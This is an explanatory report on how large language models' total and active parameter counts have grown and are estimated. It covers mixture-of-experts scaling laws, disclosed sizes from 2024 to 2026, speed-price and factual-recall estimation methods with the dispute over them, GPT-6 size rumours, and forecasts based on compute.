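With training compute fixed and no limit on total size, the loss kept falling as the models became sparser, while the best total parameter count rose and the best active count fell. A lower active count leaves compute for more training text, and the additional experts give the model more capacity to learn from it. Each level of sparsity still had a best total size, as with dense models.

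If memory limits the total size, the best design is less sparse. Making a model of fixed size sparser reduces its active parameter count, and beyond some point the model does too little computation per token. Abnar and colleagues found that the best sparsity rises with total size but falls as the training budget grows. A developer who has more compute but no more memory should therefore activate a larger share of the model.

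Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, reached the same result for fixed compute and then added the limits of real machines. They fitted a law to models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. Counting only operations, the sparsest design they allowed, with 1.5% of parameters active, always had the lowest predicted loss. But very sparse models spend more time moving data, so the chips complete fewer useful operations. The compute a cluster can deliver is

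peak speed × number of chips × time × share of peak speed achieved × share of time spent training

and the fourth factor depends on the model's design. On four servers of Nvidia B200 chips running for five days, models with less than about 4% of their parameters active could not complete the compute that the simpler law called for. The best design for that cluster was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest one. Training runs with up to 250 billion total parameters confirmed that the ranking of designs changes when one counts machine time instead of operations.

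Total size nevertheless predicts performance well when all the models in a study are sparse. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), total parameters alone accounted for 93% of the variation in performance, and active parameters for 64%. These percentages depend on how widely each count varied among the models tested. Total parameters and sparsity together accounted for 98%.

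The recommended size depends on what is scarce.

| Main limit | Recommended design | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | As sparse as possible, with a larger total and fewer active parameters | Abnar and colleagues, Sarkar and colleagues |
| Training compute and total size | Moderately sparse, and less so for larger budgets | Abnar and colleagues |
| Memory and inference cost | The largest total that fits, with fewer experts and more of them active | *Towards Principled Design* |
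| A given cluster for a given time | Less sparse than the compute-only optimum | Sarkar and colleagues |

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that about seven active experts work best in typical designs and that loss rises if a model is too sparse or too dense. The largest models in the study had 9 billion parameters. By contrast, when Moonshot designed Kimi K2, it found that adding experts at fixed compute consistently lowered the loss, according to the blog post *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). Moonshot chose 384 experts, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) recommends increasing active parameters and training text together, much like the 2022 rule for dense models. In some of the cases it analyzes, extra experts mainly change the constants in the loss formula and not the exponents, so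 they give a one-time saving, and further progress still requires more active parameters and text.

Lower loss helps more with some tasks than with others. Abnar and colleagues found that, at the same loss, sparser models did as well as denser ones on tests of knowledge and common sense but worse on reading comprehension. They suspected that the sparser models did too little computation per token. Writing out intermediate reasoning adds computation, and it helped sparse models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

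### Published sizes, 2024 to 2026

The models' developers published all the counts in the table. Alibaba's announcement of Qwen3.8 and the model card from Qwen, its model team, give the same size. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) rounds Kimi K2's counts to 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists two active-parameter counts.

| Model | Developer | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
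|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |
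| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 or 16 billion | 1.4% or 2.9% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% |

The return to large total parameter counts extends beyond Chinese labs to Mistral, whose Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters. Mistral trained it for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to Franzen. The company released the weights in late October after three more weeks of training (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

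Total size doesn't reliably indicate how much compute was used to train these models. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B, released two years earlier, has a quarter of the total parameters but took almost four times the compute.

Parameter count also doesn't reliably rank models from different generations. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash, before fine-tuning, performs about as well as that of V4-Pro, although it has about a third of the total parameters and at most a third of the active ones. DeepSeek had trained the newer model on more varied data, including images. It measured both models with its own tests, but it had no obvious reason to understate the larger model's performance.

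### Growth compared with tenfold a year

Total and active parameters have grown at different rates, so the table gives them separately.

| Interval | Months | Growth in total per year | Growth in active per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16 | 1.9-fold | 1.2-fold |
| DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3 | 19 | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 | 12 | 2.7-fold | 3.2-fold |

All of these rates are far below tenfold a year. If totals had grown tenfold a year from DeepSeek-V3, the largest model of July 2026 would have had about 26 trillion parameters, nine times as many as Kimi K3. If totals grew 2.5-fold a year from Kimi K3, a model with 100 trillion parameters would appear around mid-2030.

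DeepSeek more than doubled its total parameter count from V3 to V4-Pro but raised the active count by only a third. Moonshot tripled its active count from K2 to K3, proportionally more than it increased the total. Kimi K3 still uses about 40% fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did in 2020.

A careless choice of models can still greatly exaggerate the growth rate. Qwen's release log shows a model with 397 billion total parameters in February 2026, and the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 followed in August, a sixfold increase in six months, or about 36-fold a year. But Alibaba had kept the weights of its largest models private until Qwen3.8. One of them, Qwen-3-Max-Preview, had already passed a trillion parameters in September 2025, as Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, an article in a newspaper Alibaba owns. From that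 model to Qwen3.8, growth was at most 2.6-fold a year. Most of the apparent jump came from a change in which models Alibaba released.

### Plans for 5 to 10 trillion parameters

Several Chinese companies plan much larger models. Huxiu's September article *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026) collected the reports. None of the models in this table had been released by then.

| Company | Planned total size | Basis |
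|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 2 trillion, then 8 trillion | The Information's report on training under way and on remarks to investors |
| ByteDance | Up to 10 trillion | Unnamed sources in the Financial Times, which reported that training had begun |
| Alibaba | 5 to 10 trillion | Public statement by its chief executive |

The Alibaba plan has the best source, but the top of its range is twice the bottom, and it is still only an intention. Rumoured sizes can change quickly. According to Eastmoney, the rumoured size of the next model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, rose from 1.6 trillion parameters to between 2.5 and 3.5 trillion.

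Even these plans fall short of the old trend of tenfold growth a year. If Alibaba released its next model a year after Qwen3.8, its total parameter count would have grown 2.1-fold to 4.2-fold. DeepSeek's planned 8-trillion-parameter model is five times the size of V4-Pro. At the old rate, that increase would take about eight months, but five months after V4-Pro, DeepSeek was reportedly still training the 2-trillion-parameter model.

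The reports do not give active parameter counts, so nobody can calculate the compute needed. If a 10-trillion-parameter model had the same active share as DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3, it would use roughly 300 to 375 billion parameters per token, about twice as many as GPT-3.

### Why total sizes are growing again

Larger memory, one of the reasons given for the change, explains part of it. Developers now link dozens of chips closely enough to serve one model, and 4-bit weights take a quarter of the space of 16-bit ones, so Kimi K3 needs only four times the memory of GPT-3 for 16 times as many parameters. A model with 10 trillion parameters would take 5 terabytes at 4 bits, which would fit on 64 chips of 80 GB with almost no room left for users' text. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chip has 144 GB.

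But hardware could already hold such models in 2021, when Alibaba trained one with 10 trillion parameters on 512 chips. Better hardware has mainly made large models affordable to serve, and serving capacity is still limited. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3 because it ran short of compute.

New funding explains the planned models better than those already released. DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round in June 2026 and was close to completing a second of similar size in September, according to Huxiu. That money could pay for an 8-trillion-parameter model, but it cannot explain V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released two months before the first round. For the Chinese industry as a whole, Chang mentions both lower costs and investors' interest.

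Huxiu also argues that agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, need broad abilities. An agent may have to search, read, write code and correct errors in a single task, and one failure can ruin the result, whereas a chatbot that is weak in one area just gives some bad answers. If each of 50 steps independently has a 99% chance of success, the whole task succeeds 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds only 36% of the time. More parameters could help by storing more knowledge.

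DeepSeek's own comparison offers some support for this. V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, matched the larger V4-Pro on reasoning when allowed to think for longer, but did worse on knowledge tests and the hardest agent tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes the knowledge gap to size, but V4-Flash also has about a quarter of V4-Pro's active parameters, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of total parameters from that of active parameters. V4.1-Flash then reached comparable knowledge scores with far fewer parameters than V4-Pro, which suggests that better training can produce much of the same gain.

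In its report on Kimi K3, Moonshot also noted that open-weight developers had quickly adopted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, but most of their models had stayed near a trillion parameters. Moonshot expected that applying similar methods to models of similar size would produce similar results while the best closed models pulled further ahead, so it increased both model size and post-training. It credits Kimi K3 with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, which it attributes to changes in the model's design, training methods and data as well as greater sparsity.

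The most convincing explanation for the growth in total parameters is that extra experts add capacity without requiring more training compute. The scaling laws predict that they lower the loss for the same compute, and better load balancing and 4-bit weights have made it practical to use hundreds of experts per layer. Developers may also want the prestige of a large model, as they did in 2021. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it called the model the first open "3T-class" model and noted that Kimi models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months.

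## How outsiders estimate the size of undisclosed models

The leading American developers mostly stopped publishing the sizes of their best models after 2022, so any trend line for the largest models since then rests partly on estimates. Outsiders infer a model's size from how fast and cheaply it runs, or from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. These estimates are rough. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, those based on obscure facts range from 1.5 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on how one scores the answers.

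Thompson (2026), who maintains a table of more than 800 models, dates the decline in disclosure to about 2023, when DeepMind stopped publishing detailed training papers. He italicizes his own estimates to distinguish them from disclosed sizes. An estimate of 2 trillion parameters in his table means roughly 1 to 3 trillion. A chart that copies only the central figure omits this range and no longer distinguishes the estimate from a disclosed size.

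Training compute sometimes has to be estimated too. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list of the models that took the most compute to train, includes several whose developers disclosed too little to calculate it. Epoch AI identified candidates by checking which models scored as well as those known to have passed the 1e25 FLOP threshold, then estimated their compute.

### Serving speed and price

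Since the chips read all the active parameters for every token, a model's speed limits its size. If a server reads R bytes a second, each parameter takes up b bytes and a user receives v tokens a second, the server can read at most this many parameters per token:

R / (b × v)

In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second per user. A server with eight H100 chips can read about 27 terabytes a second from memory. At 100 tokens a second, it can read at most 270 gigabytes per token, or 135 billion parameters at 2 bytes each and 270 billion at 1 byte. At 150 tokens a second, the limits fall to 90 billion and 180 billion.

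These limits apply to active parameters when the server handles one user. With many users at once, the chips read most of a sparse model, so speed also constrains the total parameter count. But a developer can spread a model over more chips, which read more in the same time, or have a small model draft several tokens that the large one then checks in a single pass. An outsider usually doesn't know the number of chips or the number of bytes per parameter.

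Price adds a second constraint. Erdil assumed that an H200, a chip with faster memory than the H100, costs $3 an hour, so a server with eight of them costs $24 an hour. At GPT-4o's price of $10 per million output tokens, the server has to produce 2.4 million tokens an hour, or 667 a second, to cover that cost. This takes five to seven simultaneous users at GPT-4o's speeds. Serving more users at once lowers the cost per token but slows the service for each user. A larger model is slower at the same cost per token, so speed and price together narrow down a model's size.

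Erdil compared GPT-4o with its predecessors in this way.

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model to calculate the cost of serving GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it at each speed. A model one-eighth the size of GPT-4 best fit GPT-4o's price and speed, allowing for some profit. Based on the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, GPT-4o would have about 200 billion. Erdil warned that this estimate "could easily be off by a factor of 2".

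For Claude 3.5 Sonnet he guessed about 400 billion parameters. A highly optimized service might have run even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without a loss, but Anthropic probably charged well above cost, and Sonnet stayed fast when handling 100,000 tokens, which both suggest a smaller model. Both estimates depend on the GPT-4 leak and on assumptions about profit margins, and they would be too low for a model much sparser than GPT-4. Open-weight models made the estimates more believable, since Llama 3.3 70B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2 already outperformed the original GPT-4 on a broad index of tests.

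### Factual recall

The other method estimates a model's size from how well it answers factual questions, without using hardware data. Bojie Li, chief scientist at the AI assistant startup Pine AI, used 1,400 such questions to estimate the sizes of closed models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026).

A model can learn to reason more efficiently, but it has to store facts it cannot work out, such as the year an obscure college opened. Among open-weight models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month, while recall of rare facts did not improve between 2023 and April 2026. Recall might therefore be a good guide to a model's size, unlike science scores.

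Earlier experiments found that models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. This sets a minimum size for a model that knows a given number of facts, but one too low to be useful on its own. A founding year takes about 9 bits, so 1,400 such answers would fit into some 6,300 parameters. Li instead treated the questions as a sample of everything a model knows, and used models of known size to convert scores into parameter counts.

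He sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200, from famous facts to very obscure ones. One question asks when National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and a paper, colleague or institution. He used six models of increasing ability to set the boundaries between tiers. Tier 6, for example, contains questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly and Kimi K2.5 did not. A correct answer earns 1 point, a partly correct answer about a researcher earns half a point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses a point. The final score is the average across the tiers.

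Li fitted a line to the scores of 89 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

where N is the total parameter count in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 15 percentage points. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, so log₁₀(N) = (0.719 − 0.132) / 0.147 = 3.99, which gives about 9.8 trillion parameters. Li reports 9.7 trillion from the unrounded constants, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. A single extra percentage point would raise the estimate by 17%.

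To test the method, Li removed each open model in turn, refitted the line and predicted the removed model's size. The typical error was a factor of 1.59, and 88% of the predictions were within a factor of three. In the worst cases, he estimated Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

This test covers only the size range of the open models. GPT-5.5's estimated size is six times that of the largest open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and much of the estimate comes from tier 6, where the open models provide almost no calibration. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 1% on that tier, and GPT-5.5 scored 38.5%. The tier makes up a seventh of the total score, so GPT-5.5's result on it added about 5.5 points to its total and multiplied its estimated size by about 2.4. Without those points, the estimate would have been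 around 4 trillion parameters.

### The dispute over the recall estimates

The 9.7 trillion figure spread quickly on social media. Benjamin and Lawrence, two members of the forum LessWrong, then reran Li's code and published a critique, *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026). They found two problems that changed the results.

One discrepancy was in the scoring code, which replaced negative tier averages with zero, although the paper said they were left unchanged. A small model that guesses on hard questions can get so many wrong that its average for a tier falls below zero. Without the floor at zero, scores drop from about 5% to −39% for models with under 1 billion parameters, but only from 57% to 51% for those with over 500 billion. A tenfold increase in size then corresponds to about 28 points instead of 15, so a model that scores 15 points above the largest open ones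 would be about 3.4 times their size instead of ten times.

The other problem was that some questions were flawed. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers used names that several computer scientists share. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson. The answer key for another listed Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, so a model lost a point for answering databases, the subject of his most-cited work.

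Together, the two corrections lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 4.0 trillion to about 1.1 trillion. The line also fitted the open models less well, and the margin of error grew from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. Benjamin and Lawrence took the size of the change in the estimates as evidence that the method was unreliable for closed models, and did not present 1.5 trillion as the true size of GPT-5.5.

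A commenter questioned why removing the floor should count as more correct, since any scoring rule is arbitrary and the rule without the floor predicted known sizes less well. The objection is fair, but a good fit doesn't prove that a rule is correct. Benjamin and Lawrence had also tried a smaller penalty for wrong answers, which fitted the open models better than Li's rule but gave closed-model sizes that seemed too low to them.

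Li accepted the criticism. He replied that he had produced the paper, code and website with AI agents in about four days, without review, and had known it was premature. He also listed the estimates under each scoring rule. The table shows the estimates calibrated on all 89 open models.

| Points for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Fit to open models (R²) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
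| 0 | no effect | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| −0.5 | yes | 0.920 | 8.3 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| −0.5 | no | 0.878 | 3.1 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
| −1 (the paper) | yes | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| −1 | no | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion |

The paper's rule gives slightly lower estimates here than in the paper, probably because the paper used each model's higher score, with or without reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was 2.4 trillion parameters without reasoning and 5.3 trillion with it, although the model's actual parameters were the same.

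Li chose the rule that fitted the open models well. In the table, the rules with the best fits put GPT-5.5 near 8 trillion parameters. When he calibrated only on mixture-of-experts models, the pattern reversed, with the best fit giving 4.2 trillion and the worst 10.4 trillion. The estimates put GPT-5.5 anywhere from the same size as Opus 4.7 to five times larger, so even the ranking of closed models is uncertain. Li concluded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

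He has since revised the paper to drop the penalty, which makes the floor irrelevant, and replaced or reworded many of the faulty questions. Refusals remain a problem. Under the revised scoring, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 21.5 points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would imply that it is less than a twentieth of the size. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for its predecessor, so most of the gap probably comes from refusals rather than size.

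Several of Li's findings about open models survived the critique. Recall rises steadily with the logarithm of size, and recall of rare facts is no higher in newer models than in older ones of the same size. Total parameters also predict recall better than active parameters do, although Benjamin and Lawrence found a smaller advantage than the paper suggested. Typical errors were a factor of 1.49 with total counts and 1.69 with active counts.

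### How the estimates compare

Outside estimates can rarely be checked against a developer's own statement, but according to Thompson, Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that Grok-3 and Grok-4 "are based on a 3 trillion parameter model" and that Grok-5 would have 6 trillion. The table compares his statement with outside estimates. The recall column gives the figures from Li's original paper.

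| Model | Erdil (speed and price) | Li (recall) | Benjamin and Lawrence (corrected recall) | Thompson (mixed evidence) | Developer's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200 billion | 720 billion | – | 200 billion | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 400 billion | – | – | – | – |
| o1 | – | 3.5 trillion | – | 200 billion | – |
| Grok-3 | – | 2.1 trillion | – | 3 trillion | 3 trillion |
| Grok-4 | – | 3.2 trillion | – | 3 trillion | 3 trillion |
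| GPT-5 | – | 4.1 trillion | – | 3 trillion | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 5.3 trillion | – | 5 trillion | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | – | – |

Li's estimates for the two Grok models are within a factor of 1.5 of the stated size. The estimates also differ from each other by a factor of 1.5, although Musk said both models use the same base model. Li estimated that GPT-4 has 666 billion parameters, about a third of the leaked total, and the interval around that estimate just includes the leaked total.

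Thompson published an estimate of 3 trillion parameters for both Grok models before Musk disclosed their size. Both figures were correct, but they count as one successful estimate because the models share a base. He combines prices, test scores, chip supply, comparisons with open models, rumours, and private information from several developers, so nobody else can repeat his calculation. He also cites Erdil's figure of 200 billion parameters as independent support for his own estimate of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but Erdil gave that figure for GPT-4o.

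The two estimates of GPT-4o's size, 200 billion and 720 billion parameters, differ by more than either method's typical error. The two methods' ranges overlap only between about 240 and 400 billion. Both methods could be roughly right if GPT-4o is much sparser than GPT-4, because speed depends heavily on active parameters and recall depends more on the total.

### Rumours about models of 2026

The best-known rumour of 2026 was that GPT-6 had 10 trillion parameters. On 10 August, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 published *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), which attributed the figure to several unnamed people who had described a new OpenAI base model in July. The headline presented the figure as a rumour, but the article's opening sentence stated it as fact. The article also described a larger model, code-named Doug, which it said was not GPT-6.

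Three weeks later the same outlet, 新智元, published a different account, also from leakers. *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成，参数高达10万亿* (2026) identified Doug as the base of GPT-6 and attributed the 10 trillion parameters to its successor, code-named Bel. After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the rumour shifted to later models.

By the end of October, the number had grown to 12 trillion in the headline of *OpenAI新模型12万亿参数大怪物曝光* (梦瑶, 2026). Social media users had found the name "GPT-6.2 Betelgeuse" in a screenshot from a model-tracking site and guessed that it was Bel and had more than 10 trillion parameters. In under three months, people had attributed roughly the same parameter count to GPT-6, its successor and "GPT-6.2 Betelgeuse".

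Better-informed observers did expect models of about this size. In late August, SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI's inference chip would be useful for "future 10–20 trillion parameter models", as quoted on the *GPT-6* page of Thompson's website. This makes the rumoured size plausible for some OpenAI model but doesn't show that GPT-6 has it. If anything, the word "future" suggests that SemiAnalysis did not think such models were already in service.

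### Erdil's two forecasts

In December 2024 Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He expected these models in the first half of 2025. He also gave a 60% chance that the largest sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after those models came out.

The first forecast looks more right than wrong, but the public evidence is too weak to settle it. Musk put Grok-3 at 3 trillion parameters, clearly above the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Li's original estimates also put GPT-5 above 1.8 trillion, but put Claude Opus 4 (1.4 trillion) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.2 trillion) below it. All four are larger than the 666 billion that Li's method gives for GPT-4, which is the fairer comparison because some of the method's errors should affect both sides.

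However, 新智元 claims that OpenAI built every model from o1 to GPT-5.5 on a base from the time of GPT-4o. If that base has about 200 billion parameters, GPT-5 is far smaller than GPT-4 and the forecast was wrong about OpenAI. The claim is hard to reconcile with the recall scores, which were 55% for GPT-4o and 66% for GPT-5. Li also found that successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rarely gave the same wrong answers to obscure questions, which suggests OpenAI had retrained them on different data. But that test used few questions, and OpenAI has not confirmed either account.

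If the forecast also covered open-weight models, it was probably wrong, because none in the earlier table passed 1.8 trillion parameters until Kimi K3 in July 2026.

The second forecast cannot be graded until 2028. Its threshold of tenfold growth in three years is about 2.15-fold a year. If a GPT-6 with the rumoured 10 trillion parameters came out in September 2026, sizes would have grown 2.2-fold a year since Grok-3 in February 2025, almost exactly the threshold rate. The largest open-weight models have grown slightly faster, at 2.5-fold a year, but they started well below the closed ones and were partly catching up. Grok-5's announced 6 trillion parameters are only twice Grok-3's count.

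The starting size matters more than any of these rates. If Grok-3 is the starting point, a model would need 30 trillion parameters by early 2028 to prove Erdil wrong, and no rumoured model is close to that size. If the true starting size was nearer 1 trillion, a 10-trillion-parameter model would be enough.

Erdil also estimated that 2024 hardware could probably serve a model with 100 trillion parameters, the size given in the old projection, at 10 to 20 tokens a second for about $3,000 per million output tokens, 300 times the price of GPT-4o. At that price, he wrote, using the model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person for the task. He guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that spent more time reasoning, though he called this speculation.

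## What parameter counts tracked, and which input forecasts better

Training compute limits how fast dense models can grow. Compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the annual growth factors of N and D must multiply to g. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated g at 4 to 5, both for notable models in general and for the largest ones. At that rate, model sizes could not keep growing tenfold a year, even if developers used all the extra compute to add parameters.

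### Dividing the growth in compute

The table applies g = 4 and g = 5 to three ways of spending the extra compute. The dates are extrapolated at each rate from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in May 2020.

| Use of extra compute | Growth in parameters per year | Growth in tokens per year | 100 trillion parameters reached | Compute growth needed for tenfold growth in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on parameters | 4 to 5-fold | none | 2024 | 10-fold a year |
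| 2020 allocation rule | 2.8 to 3.2-fold | 1.5-fold | late 2025 to late 2026 | 23-fold a year |
| 2022 allocation rule | 2.0 to 2.2-fold | 2.0 to 2.2-fold | 2028 to 2029 | 100-fold a year |

The last row is still too optimistic, because GPT-3 had more than three times as many parameters as the 2022 rule recommends for its compute. Starting from the recommended 51 billion parameters moves the date to between late 2029 and early 2031.

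Model sizes could grow faster than this for a while because language models started far behind the largest training runs, which in the late 2010s were in other fields, such as game playing. Their developers could catch up by using computers that already existed. Epoch AI found that growth in compute for the ten largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020 (90% interval: April 2019 to December 2021), close to the release of GPT-3, when these models reached the level of the largest runs in AI as a whole.

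The limit applies only to active parameters, so Alibaba's sparse model could reach 10 trillion total parameters in 2021 with less compute than was needed to train GPT-3.

### Whether the 2022 finding ended the trend

Growth in model size had already slowed before DeepMind showed in 2022 that large models needed more text, the finding commonly given as the reason sizes stopped growing. Between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, size grew 2.2-fold a year and the amount of training text fell slightly, so compute grew only about twofold a year. Size grew more slowly because Microsoft and Nvidia had not increased compute very much, not because they had moved it from parameters to text.

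Google announced PaLM within days of DeepMind's paper, so it must have planned the model well before. PaLM used eight times GPT-3's compute, with 3.1 times the parameters and 2.6 times the text. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the increase in compute had already gone into text.

The finding did have a large effect on what came next. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 64 times as much as GPT-3. A dense model trained with that compute could have had very different sizes:

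| Rule | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens, as for GPT-3 | 11 trillion |
| 2020 rule, starting from GPT-3 | 3.6 trillion |
| 2022 rule, 20 tokens per parameter | 410 billion |

The leaked description of GPT-4 gives 1.8 trillion total parameters, but only about 280 billion active ones. Llama 3.1 405B is firmer evidence because Meta published its figures. It used about 120 times GPT-3's compute, with 2.3 times the parameters and 52 times the training text.

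Slower growth in compute had ended tenfold growth in model size by 2021. Without the 2022 finding on compute-optimal scaling, sizes would probably have kept growing three- to fivefold a year, and the largest dense models would have passed a trillion parameters by 2023. That finding made much smaller models the better choice, and the cost of serving users then pushed sizes down further.

### Size, compute and capability after 2021

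The market research firm Omdia estimates that the parameter counts of the largest models have grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after rising more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021 (BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) reprints its summary). The 5% figure is plausible only if the starting point includes sparse models. At that rate, starting from Megatron-Turing NLG's 530 billion parameters, the largest model of April 2026 would have had about 660 billion, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 1.6 trillion. Google's sparse Switch Transformer had the same total in January 2021, so starting from that model would give no growth. Omdia's estimate also predates Kimi K3, since Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported the estimate in April.

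Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell links the slowdown to agents, which get some of their performance from tools that run on ordinary processors. This may help explain why model sizes stayed low in 2025, but growth had already slowed in 2021, before agents were widely used.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years. It warns that these counts probably understate real growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish their models' sizes.

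According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. The scale is arbitrary, so 14 points doesn't mean 14%, but the rise accelerated while reported model sizes were almost flat.

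The table lists scores from Epoch AI's index alongside the sizes and compute of some open models. Compute is 6 × N × D, using active parameters for N.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 109.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 113.6 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 111.7 |
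| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 122.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |

From LLaMA 65B to Qwen2.5-72B, parameter count rose by about a tenth, training compute rose 14-fold, and the score rose by 19 points. A forecast based on parameter count would have missed nearly all of that progress. Among Meta's models, more compute always went with a higher score.

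Compute predicts performance much less accurately when the models come from different developers. Falcon-180B took more than four times the compute of Llama 2 70B and scored about the same. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of its compute. Such differences come from better data, training methods and model designs, and these improvements accumulate over time. Epoch AI estimates that greater scale produced about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024, which leaves about a third for other factors.

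### Forecasting from compute

Forecasts from compute would have been far more accurate than forecasts from parameter counts. Epoch AI tested this by extending several growth rates from GPT-3 to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The table adds the tenfold rule for size and gives calculated results for the two rates that use only data from before GPT-3.

| Trend extended from GPT-3 | Forecast for March 2023 | Estimated or leaked value for GPT-4 | Error |
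|---|---|---|---|
| Size, tenfold a year | 110 trillion parameters | 1.8 trillion | 60 times too high |
| Compute, 4-fold a year | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 times too low |
| Compute, 5-fold a year | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too high |
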